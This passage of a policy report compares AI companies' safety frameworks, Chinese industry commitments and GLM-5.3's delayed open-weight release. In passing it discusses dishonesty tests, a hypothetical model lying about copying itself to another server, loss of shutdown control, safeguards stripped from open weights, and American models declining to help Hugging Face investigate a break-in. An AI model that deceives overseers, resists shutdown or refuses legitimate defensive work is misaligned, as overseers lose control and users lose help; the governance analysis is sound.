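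Naver has a better record on its own internal procedures. In 2024 it promised to add the framework to CHEC, a process from 2022 in which staff consult on the ethics of a planned AI service, and to define its safety organisation more clearly. It has done both. CHEC 2.0 now covers safety as well as ethics, and the AI Safety Center advises the teams that build services and trains them in safety. The board's risk management committee still makes the final decisions.

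Naver says it applied CHEC 2.0 to one product, its AI Tab, which it unveiled in June 2026, and reviewed safety at every stage from design to launch (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*). Lee does not report what the reviewers found or whether Naver changed anything as a result.

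## Zhipu and the Chinese texts: commitments without a company framework

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that makes the GLM language models and calls itself Z.ai abroad, also promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Unlike Naver, it still hadn't done so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026.

Zhipu has not published a safety framework, so there is no text to check for borrowed tiers or testing intervals. But it has answered questions about its safety practices and signed a set of Chinese commitments that resemble the Seoul text. In August 2026 it also delayed publishing a model's weights because of the model's capabilities.

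### Zhipu's answers to a survey

Five of the nine companies in the index answered the institute's survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. On the question about its framework, it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The institute wrote that option, including the "yet", so Zhipu's answer is not a promise to publish one.

Zhipu also answered that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous abilities before release. The other four companies had done so. Zhipu's safety team, which it calls its Safety Center, has ten or more technical staff and works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. Zhipu listed no team for longer-term safety research, which the survey also asked about.

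When a company publishes a model's weights, it is especially important to test how capable the model becomes when trained further to do a dangerous task, because someone who downloads the weights could do the same. Zhipu reported such tests for deception and autonomy, but not for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI had run them for biology and cyberattacks on its open-weight model gpt-oss.

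Zhipu gave more reassuring answers about emergencies. It ticked all five measures on the institute's list, including a tested ability to roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, a full emergency drill in the past year and a response plan with a named commander. These measures work well for a model that runs on Zhipu's own servers but are much less effective for one whose weights are public, because Zhipu cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded.

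Zhipu reported a formal policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. This answer is hard to interpret because the institute defined the threshold as a level of risk that rules out deployment under the company's own safety framework, and Zhipu has not published one. Zhipu may have an internal threshold, or it may have been thinking of Chinese law, which requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the incident to the authorities. That duty applies to illegal content, though, and a model can exceed a risk threshold before it has produced any.

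Zhipu said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI safe and controllable, but had not published it because the field was changing quickly and many uncertainties remained. This is a weak reason, because Anthropic published its first policy with one level undefined and Google DeepMind called its first framework exploratory. Both revised their texts as they learned more, and Zhipu could have done the same.

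The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks. Mistral, a French company that also signed at Seoul without publishing a framework, got an F, while xAI, which has one, got a D. The institute attributes Zhipu's grade largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership, and criticises Zhipu for "complete passivity" in leaving the gravest risks to government guidance.

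Zhipu's management doesn't seem to dismiss those risks. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. The heads of the other eight companies did not sign.

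### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions, published an expanded version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Despite its title, the document is a list of seven industry-wide promises, none of which commits a signatory to publish its own safety framework.

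The revision added international cooperation, which is now the seventh commitment, and the prevention of risks from frontier AI, which is now part of the sixth. The table compares the 2025 version with the eight paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Closest Chinese commitment, July 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life cycle | Manage risks throughout development and deployment (I); red-team models before release or update (II) | The Chinese tests focus on general abilities and on fields such as education, medicine and law |
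| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model is | Set "risk baselines" (I) | The baselines need not mark an intolerable risk, and nobody has to track a model's distance from them |
| III. Describe safeguards, including security for unreleased weights | Protect training and business data (III) and infrastructure (IV) | No mention of model weights |
| IV. Plan for a model that reaches a threshold; do not develop or deploy it if no safeguard is enough | Set out processes for responding to risks (I) | No promise to halt |
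| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Conduct frontier safety research (VI) | The Chinese promise concerns research in general, not the ability to meet the other commitments |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Set up a safety team and name a leader (I) | The Chinese promise is more specific |
| VII. Report publicly on how the company carries out the commitments | Disclose safety practices and a model's functions, suitable fields, limitations and risks (V) | The Chinese promise has no stated exception for commercial secrets |
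| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing models and the framework | Exchange experience internationally (VII) | Outsiders have no role in assessing a particular model |

The 2025 commitments lack the parts that make up an if-then rule. Instead of thresholds, the Chinese edition calls for baselines that fit "actual needs", and the English edition calls for "realistic" ones. A company could meet either standard by setting a minimum score on a reliability test, and no baseline it chooses obliges it to stop.

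The second commitment, on testing, has a similar weakness for severe risks, because a developer can meet much of it by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal answers. The sixth commitment requires companies to study and prevent misuse in "frontier fields", but the signatories did not define these fields, whereas the first three policies had named particular dangers.

In some areas, the Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul commitments. Signatories promise to detect training data that someone has tampered with to corrupt the model, and to regularly attack their own infrastructure to find weaknesses. They also promise "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models. This promise matters a lot for Zhipu, but the commitments don't specify what would be appropriate for a model that could help with serious crimes.

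#### What the signatories took from Seoul

The December 2024 version probably drew on the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. He found similar promises and sometimes identical language, and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. The Seoul organisers had also approached Chinese companies before the summit, so some would have known about the plans even though only Zhipu signed.

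But most of the shared language comes from a list of existing good practices that the Seoul signatories endorsed in addition to the eight numbered paragraphs. The list includes red teaming, public reports on a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and the use of frontier AI to help solve the world's greatest problems. All three have close counterparts in the Chinese commitments. The list closely follows promises that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies made to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework.

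The Chinese signatories mainly adopted ideas that predate the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies. They left out the thresholds and the promise to stop that those policies had developed. Their commitments are good evidence that the Seoul summit influenced Chinese industry, but poor evidence that the three companies' frameworks did.

Singer suggests that red lines were left out because the Chinese government wanted AI to strengthen the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it would not overregulate. He also argues that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international effort, because a policy has more lasting legitimacy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. This would explain why the companies signed a separate text instead of the Seoul one.

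The two editions of the 2025 commitments also seem to be written for different audiences. In the Chinese edition, the signatories describe self-discipline as a key to winning the trust of society, where the English edition has "the international community".

The commitments may still have more effect than their wording suggests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote that it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing to put the commitments into practice. Singer points out that an earlier pledge by the alliance laid the foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If Zhipu expects these commitments to become law too, it has a reason to prepare for the data protection, testing and disclosure they contain, but not for capability thresholds.

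### Red and yellow lines from Shanghai

Chinese institutions wrote red lines into a text that no company had signed. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, helped launch the industry commitments in July 2025. The same month, it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sets out six steps for developers: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them, reducing them and governing the whole process.

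The thresholds come in pairs. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. Together they create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

This is an if-then rule, which the industry commitments lack. The red line works much like the capability thresholds in Anthropic's first policy, and the yellow line resembles Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early warning tests.

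The resemblance is structural, and it is weaker evidence of borrowing than G42's two numbered scales. Engineers in many industries set an alarm level below a danger level, and traffic-light colours are an obvious way to label them. The term "red lines" was also already common in AI safety discussions. Chinese and Western scientists had called for red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before Google DeepMind published its first framework.

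Other parts of the scheme are more distinctive. Shanghai AI Laboratory assesses a risk by the setting in which the model is used, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. The same model could therefore be in the green zone inside a closed company system and in the yellow zone as a public download. In the first versions of the three pioneers' policies, whether a rule applied depended more on the model's abilities. The laboratory also follows what it calls the AI-45° Law, which holds that capability and safety should rise together, along the diagonal of a graph with one on each axis.

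The laboratory tested recent models against the scheme in a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

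The framework binds no company. An outside laboratory can put a model in the yellow zone, but only the developer can then restrict it or hold back its weights. The framework still gave Chinese developers a detailed if-then rule in their own language, from a respected domestic institution, by the middle of 2025. Zhipu could have based its missing document on that rule instead of an American one.

### GLM-5.2: an open release

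Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to SemiAnalysis, it used the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model almost without restriction. Two government bodies then tested the model. One of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model performed about as well in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

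The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from early to mid 2025. The smaller gap weakens the argument that a company behind the leaders has no severe risks to report on yet, because defenders have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

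CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but it refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, and its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. In 2023, Anthropic had made a similar assumption about stolen models.

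### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, but this time it did not publish the weights at once. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu would hold them back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because of how capable it considered the model at finding and exploiting security flaws. In its launch post, quoted by traeai, the company acknowledged "clear dual-use risks", since the same abilities help both attackers and defenders.

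Results in Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, help to explain the concern. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, and the other two tests measure how well it can exploit flaws.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

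GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed the two American models at finding flaws but was well behind them at exploiting flaws. Even so, it solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Axios notes that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but Zhipu wrote that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in some of the testing rules that companies had borrowed from one another. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training, the training a model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text. A company that used only the size of its base model to decide when to test would have had no reason to test again. Even testing every three months might have been too infrequent, since the two releases were only two months apart. Google DeepMind's current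 rule, which depends on gains in capability, would suit this case better.

#### What Zhipu did during the delay

Zhipu gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it released the weights. This was an improvement, since it had reported no external testing before release in the survey. According to SemiAnalysis, other customers could already use the model through Zhipu's online services, so Zhipu had mainly delayed the release of the weights. For those services, Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

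*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The researcher saw it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on 28 August. Zhipu had announced the length of the delay before its partners finished testing, whereas a pause under Anthropic's first policy had no fixed end. Zhipu may have been ready to extend the delay if the tests went badly, but it had not said which results would prompt an extension.

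The model card also gives no results from the safety evaluation, only from 16 benchmarks, mostly for coding and office work. Without the safety results, outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu fixed the problems that had worried it or simply waited two weeks. Writing for Anthropic, a competitor, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

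#### The case for opening the model

Zhipu had a serious argument for releasing the weights, which is that defenders need powerful tools too. It reported that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, and it offered to scan open-source software for its maintainers. In one example reported by Axios, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models had stopped them from helping.

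This is a good reason to give defenders access, but not necessarily to give everyone the weights. Zhipu could have kept giving the model to security teams under supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these lasting restrictions with Zhipu's temporary one. Registration is slower and shuts out some legitimate users, as Hugging Face's experience suggests. But a company can tighten it later, whereas Zhipu acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

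Delaying the release of an open-weight model can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool, although two weeks is short for organisations that take months to update their software. It can also give the developer time to discover that the model is too dangerous to release. A delay can't make the safeguards permanent, because users can remove them once they have the weights.

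A framework modelled on the first three policies would therefore have forced Zhipu to consider, before it trained GLM-5.3, what it would do if the model became good enough at hacking to require reliable safeguards. If no safeguard stays reliable once the weights are public, the company must either keep the weights private or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. That could be awkward for a business built on open models, and it may be one reason why Zhipu has not written a framework. But Meta published one while releasing open weights, which suggests that it is possible. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta now requires safeguards for such releases to withstand further training by attackers.

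Zhipu's delay was a real precaution because it changed when the company released a model. G42 has not shown that its eight levels have ever changed the timing of a release. But Zhipu decided this for one model, after seeing what that model could do. It has not said what level of ability would lead it to delay another release, who would decide, or what would persuade it to keep the weights private.

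## Later signatories in North America: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Magic, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA

G42 and Naver both borrowed from earlier texts, but two cases are too few to show that developers outside the West copy more than other latecomers. Seven North American companies also wrote frameworks after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Magic's was out by August 2024 and the other six by March 2025, so most of them could draw on the same examples as G42.

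Microsoft took more wording from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind than G42 or Naver did, though it surely had the staff to write its own. Amazon and Magic also borrowed, but less. Meta, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA mostly developed their own approaches at first. Western developers therefore copy too, but two non-Western frameworks, G42's and Naver's, are too few to tell whether copying is somewhat more common among non-Western developers.

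### Borrowed phrases at Microsoft, Amazon and Magic

The table puts phrases from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), from Amazon and from Magic next to the closest phrases in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies. Magic's wording and some of Microsoft's come from reprints by METR.

| Later framework | Its wording | Pioneer's policy | Its wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "pre-mitigation score of low, medium, high, or critical" | OpenAI, December 2023 | "post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" |
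| Microsoft, February 2025 | "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Identical |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Identical except for a comma |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware" | Anthropic, October 2024 | "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware" |
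| Amazon, by March 2025 | "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Magic, by August 2024 | "Our current understanding suggests at least four threat models" | Anthropic, September 2023 | "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources" |
| Magic, by August 2024 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling" | Anthropic, October 2024 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |

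#### Microsoft

A shared scale from low to critical is weak evidence that Microsoft borrowed from OpenAI, but Microsoft also copied the procedure for using it. Microsoft scores a model before adding safeguards, scores it again afterwards, and releases it only if the second score is low or medium. OpenAI had set out that procedure, with the same cut-off, 14 months earlier.

Microsoft then filled in OpenAI's outline with details from Google DeepMind. It defined its critical level of autonomy with 13 consecutive words from Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research. It also copied a description of secure workstations from Google DeepMind's security levels, which Google DeepMind replaced with RAND's in the same month that Microsoft published. Google DeepMind had required these workstations at its second-highest level, and at the highest level people generally had no access to the weights.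 Microsoft made the workstations a likely requirement for "critical" models, its own top level, together with physical limits on how fast data can leave, but it did not copy the stricter restriction on access to the weights.

For cyberattacks, Microsoft used Anthropic's examples, which METR was already quoting in November 2024. They include finding chains of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic had listed these abilities as needing more investigation and had set no threshold for them, but Microsoft used them to define its high level of risk.

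Google DeepMind used "safety buffer" to mean the margin between an early warning and the dangerous level. Microsoft borrowed the term but doesn't specify a margin, unless it means the gap between "medium" and "high". Its passage headed "Post-mitigation capability assessment and safety buffer" describes only the second round of scoring and a promise to pause development and deployment if Microsoft can't reduce a risk enough. Naver had already left out the same margin when it adopted Google DeepMind's testing interval.

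Microsoft's main original idea is a simpler first round of tests. It runs general benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, long texts and software engineering, on every model that it expects to be among the most advanced or that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Only models with "frontier capabilities" go on to the more demanding tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. This saves effort on the many small models Microsoft builds. But a footnote defines frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one area, or better performance than theirs in most areas. Read literally, this definition lets a Microsoft model that only equals the best rival skip the dangerous-capability tests. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

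The February 2026 revision of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* omits that footnote but keeps the workstations and the four-step scale, which OpenAI invented and had replaced with two thresholds ten months earlier. The revision also borrows from a new source, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It adds the risk that people can no longer "reliably" direct, modify or shut down a model, and the risk of a model that can "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs". Both closely follow the Code as METR reprints it. Microsoft also replaced its computing threshold with the definitions in European, Californian and New York law.

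#### Amazon

Amazon borrowed a name and a format. Its term "Critical Capability Thresholds" combines Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" with "capability thresholds", Google DeepMind's description of those levels. The term almost certainly originated with Google DeepMind, since "critical capability" is not an obvious phrase and the Seoul text doesn't contain it. METR gave Amazon feedback on the framework and may have pointed it towards Google DeepMind's model.

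Amazon adopted much less of the substance behind the name. Its framework has one threshold in each of three fields (weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research), while Google DeepMind started with seven thresholds in four fields. It also has no numbered levels of security or deployment safeguards. A model reaches Amazon's threshold for AI research only when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of models that pose severe risks. Google DeepMind also had a lower threshold for a model that significantly speeds up research, which would not by itself cross any of Amazon's thresholds.

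Amazon will not deploy a model that crosses a threshold until the safeguards are adequate and senior leaders have approved them. This rule is firmer than the one in the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, which allowed more precise tests instead of a halt. But Amazon has no condition for halting development, although a model that can automate research could be dangerous inside the company before any customer sees it.

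#### Magic

Magic's threshold for AI research is worded almost the same as Anthropic's, but the dates don't support the idea that Magic copied it. METR had listed Magic's policy by August 2024, while the shared wording appears in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 15 October. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in May, previews that revision without using the shared wording.

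The match is too close to be a coincidence, and Anthropic may therefore have taken the wording from Magic. But the available reprints of this passage date from 2025, so Magic may instead have revised its policy after October. Both companies could also have taken the phrase from someone else, such as METR, which had advised Anthropic.

Anthropic defines the phrase in more detail. "Effective scaling" means growth in effective compute, and *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Anthropic's definition of a dramatic acceleration. A model crosses the threshold if, within one year, the effective compute behind the world's most capable model grows by as much as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Magic gives no such figure in the passage that METR reprints.

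Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, introduced its list of dangers with "Our current understanding suggests at least two general sources" of catastrophic risk. Magic began its own list with the same first six words, but named four dangers instead of two. Magic therefore did work from Anthropic's first policy, though the origin of the later phrase is less clear.

Magic was more specific about cyberattacks than any of the pioneers. One of its warning signs is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-day flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth. Another is a model that would give a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure after three months and $1 million of computing. These signs would be hard to measure, but they are specific enough that two testers would be looking for the same thing.

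### Meta's scenarios

Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes and threat scenarios, for cyberattacks as well as for biology and chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a company may do better to test for particular attacks, because the same ability can serve good and bad purposes and capabilities are only an indirect sign of risk.

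Each of Meta's cyberattack scenarios gives testers an attack to simulate and an idea of what would count as success. In one, a model breaks into a fully updated, well-protected company network and steals its most important secrets without human help, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge. In another, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more. A third covers automated fraud, including long scams in which the swindler first builds a relationship with the victim.

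This departure made Meta's framework stronger in one respect. It explicitly links capabilities to their potential real-world effects. Frameworks often don't do this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's risk modelling the best among the 12 companies.

But Meta undermined these scenarios by counting a model as over the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of them. If two companies each had a model that could break into the protected network, neither model would uniquely enable the attack, because the attacker could use the other one. Meta may have meant only that existing tools were not enough, but its wording allows the looser reading.

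Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, closes that gap by testing whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta had been the most original of the later signatories, but this version borrows from the pioneers and brings it closer to them. The new title recalls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the "preparedness reports" promised for each frontier release recall OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Meta also sets aside some dangers that need "research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured", the same words OpenAI had used in April 2025 for the dangers it was not yet ready to track.

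The reports could matter more than the wording of the frameworks. Meta promises to publish its test results, the safeguards it used and its reasons for releasing a model, and to explain, as far as it safely can, what it has withheld. It also promises to assess the risk of catastrophe from models it uses only internally.

### xAI's numbers

xAI departed from the pioneers by setting numerical limits. Microsoft had deliberately chosen thresholds in words, arguing that they were more flexible while the science of testing was young. xAI's approach has the opposite advantage, because a number leaves less room for a company to talk itself into a release.

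xAI's limit for loss of control uses a test called MASK, which measures honesty. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then put it under pressure to lie and compare the answers. As METR quotes the rule, the company will deploy a system only with "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2".

xAI's rule is easy to check, but a very unreliable model can pass it. The limit is lying half the time, so a model that lied on 499 of 1,000 questions would pass. The rule would also allow dishonesty to more than quadruple from one version to the next, for example from 100 lies to 450.

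A stricter threshold would fix only part of the problem. MASK measures how often a model lies when pressured to, but the danger is that people lose control of a capable system. A much more capable model that lies once in a hundred answers, about whether it has copied itself to another server, could be far more dangerous than a weak chatbot that lies constantly. Anthropic's self-copying tasks from 2023 tested that danger better because they measured whether a model could keep itself running without human help.

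Still, outsiders can judge the number for themselves, and half is clearly a lenient limit for dishonesty. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticises Anthropic for not explaining how it defined its thresholds, and points out that Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons capabilities only with selected organisations. Other outsiders therefore can't judge whether that list is too lenient.

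xAI's departure therefore made its framework easier to check, but the limit it chose made the framework weaker. The framework was also incomplete because it had no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. xAI left one out because outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional, and it relied on the models' refusals in the meantime. An if-then rule is supposed to settle what happens when models are no longer less capable than a professional.

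### Cohere and NVIDIA

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, wrote mainly about risks to its customers. According to METR, its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. These priorities are sensible for such a company, because a bank that uses a model to sort loan applications is much more likely to discriminate against someone than to help make a pathogen. But the Seoul commitments ask for a framework about severe risks, and most of Cohere's framework is about other risks.

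NVIDIA kept more of the risks listed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and manipulation, and adds large-scale unlawful discrimination. It assigns a model to a risk category based on the model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. Considering intended use makes sense for software that controls factory machines, for example, but it helps less against misuse because an attacker can ignore the intended use.

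Both departures made the frameworks weaker on severe risks, because neither company has capability thresholds. Their models may not need thresholds yet, but G42 was in much the same position and wrote them anyway.

### METR's nine common elements

METR checks each framework for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, a schedule for tests, accountability, and a process for updates. Adding up its lists from March 2025 and December 2025 shows how many of these elements each company's framework includes.

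| Framework | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 9 | None |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | None |
| G42 | 9 | 9 | None |
| Microsoft | 9 | 9 | None |
| Meta | 8 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | 7 | Halting deployment; full capabilities |
| xAI | 5 | 6 | Halting development; full capabilities; schedule |
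| Naver | 5 | 5 | Thresholds; weight security; halting development; full capabilities |
| NVIDIA | 3 | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; full capabilities; schedule |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 | Thresholds; halting deployment and development; full capabilities; schedule |

The two non-Western frameworks differ here. G42's is level with the pioneers', while Naver's is near the bottom with NVIDIA's and Cohere's.

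The count is better evidence of how closely the later frameworks resemble the first three than of how safe they are. METR based its list on what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common, then looked for the same parts in the nine later ones. Those three companies were bound to do well, and a company that invented a better safeguard would get no credit for it. Meta's detailed scenarios also earn the same single point for thresholds as G42's short list of two dangers.

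A point also shows only that METR found a relevant passage. xAI gets a point each for capability thresholds and deployment conditions, though its honesty limit would stop very few models. Amazon and Naver both get a point for their test schedules, but Amazon specifies the dangerous abilities it will test for and Naver did not. For some elements, METR requires only a stated intention.

The totals also depend partly on how METR reads the frameworks. Between March and December, Meta gained a point for its schedule, Cohere gained one for deployment mitigations, and NVIDIA gained two, one for accountability and one for halting development. METR's December list gives new version numbers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for these three companies, so METR may have read the same texts more generously.

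A company can also weaken a rule without lowering its count. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities at least every six months. Under the 2026 version, it repeats them only when a deployed model's risk changes materially, which would still count as a schedule. METR based Anthropic's nine points on version 2.2 of its policy, written before the company made its promise to pause depend on its competitors. The current version, 3.4, still contains conditions for delaying development, so it could get the same point for a much weaker promise.

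## Texts written for others to reuse: METR's example framework and the legal checklists

Some of the wording frameworks share comes from texts written for reuse, several of them by METR. Besides comparing companies' frameworks, METR has offered sample wording since 2023, and in 2025 it released a complete example framework that anyone may copy. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since turned much of the same content into legal checklists.

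### METR's five components

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first policy. METR listed five components of a good policy and offered sample language for each in a companion guide:

- Limits are the test results that would make it unsafe to continue.
- Protections are the safeguards a company needs to contain catastrophic risks.
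- Evaluation covers the procedures for catching early warning signs.
- Response means being ready to pause.
- Accountability covers outside checks and careful changes to the policy itself.

The nine elements that METR later looked for in companies' frameworks closely match these five components. Limits match one element, capability thresholds, and the other four components match two each. Protections, for instance, cover deployment mitigations and the security of model weights. METR had drawn the elements from the first three policies, but it had helped to shape at least two of those. Google DeepMind cited METR's page in the first footnote of its version 1.0. A high count of these elements in a company's framework is therefore partly a sign that the company followed METR's own proposal.

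METR hoped that several developers would write voluntary policies, that outsiders would compare and criticise them, and that the tested practices would then inform regulation. It expected outsiders to seek higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

METR also suggested an exception that would let a careful developer continue if its competitors were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, from 2026, is based on a similar worry about competitors.

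METR's first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from August 2024, went further towards reusable text by arranging excerpts from the three existing policies by topic. It was meant as a description, but a company that had just promised at Seoul to write a framework could also use the excerpts as models. The Frontier Model Forum's members had their own guide, *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which lists "containment measures" against theft alongside "deployment mitigations" against misuse. OpenAI had used the same two terms in 2023, but a later company that uses both may have taken them from the Forum rather than directly from OpenAI.

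### A form for companies behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a form with blanks to fill in. METR probably wrote it between December 2024 and March 2025, because it cites a paper from December 2024 and links to the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements* rather than the March 2025 one.

The form is for developers whose models trail the best ones. Such a company runs benchmarks that are easy to run and checks that its models score below a general limit, that they score below separate limits for dangerous subjects, and that nobody has specially trained them on chemical or biological data. Once any of these conditions fails, the company must start thorough tests and prepare stronger safeguards. A company therefore can't use being behind the leaders as an excuse to report nothing, because it has to say in advance how it would notice that it had caught up.

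METR's example framework leaves blank lines for the limits and for the definitions of the dangerous capabilities, and "[committee]" and "[role/team]" mark where the company should enter who is responsible. The testing schedule is already filled in, and it comes from Anthropic or matches Anthropic's exactly: a fourfold increase in effective compute, as in 2023, or six months, as in October 2024. For sample thresholds, METR refers drafters to Karnofsky's December 2024 paper. This referral makes METR, which G42 names as a collaborator on its framework, a more likely source of the phrases G42 shares with that paper, though the example framework may have come out too late for G42 to use.

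### The example framework and its three editions

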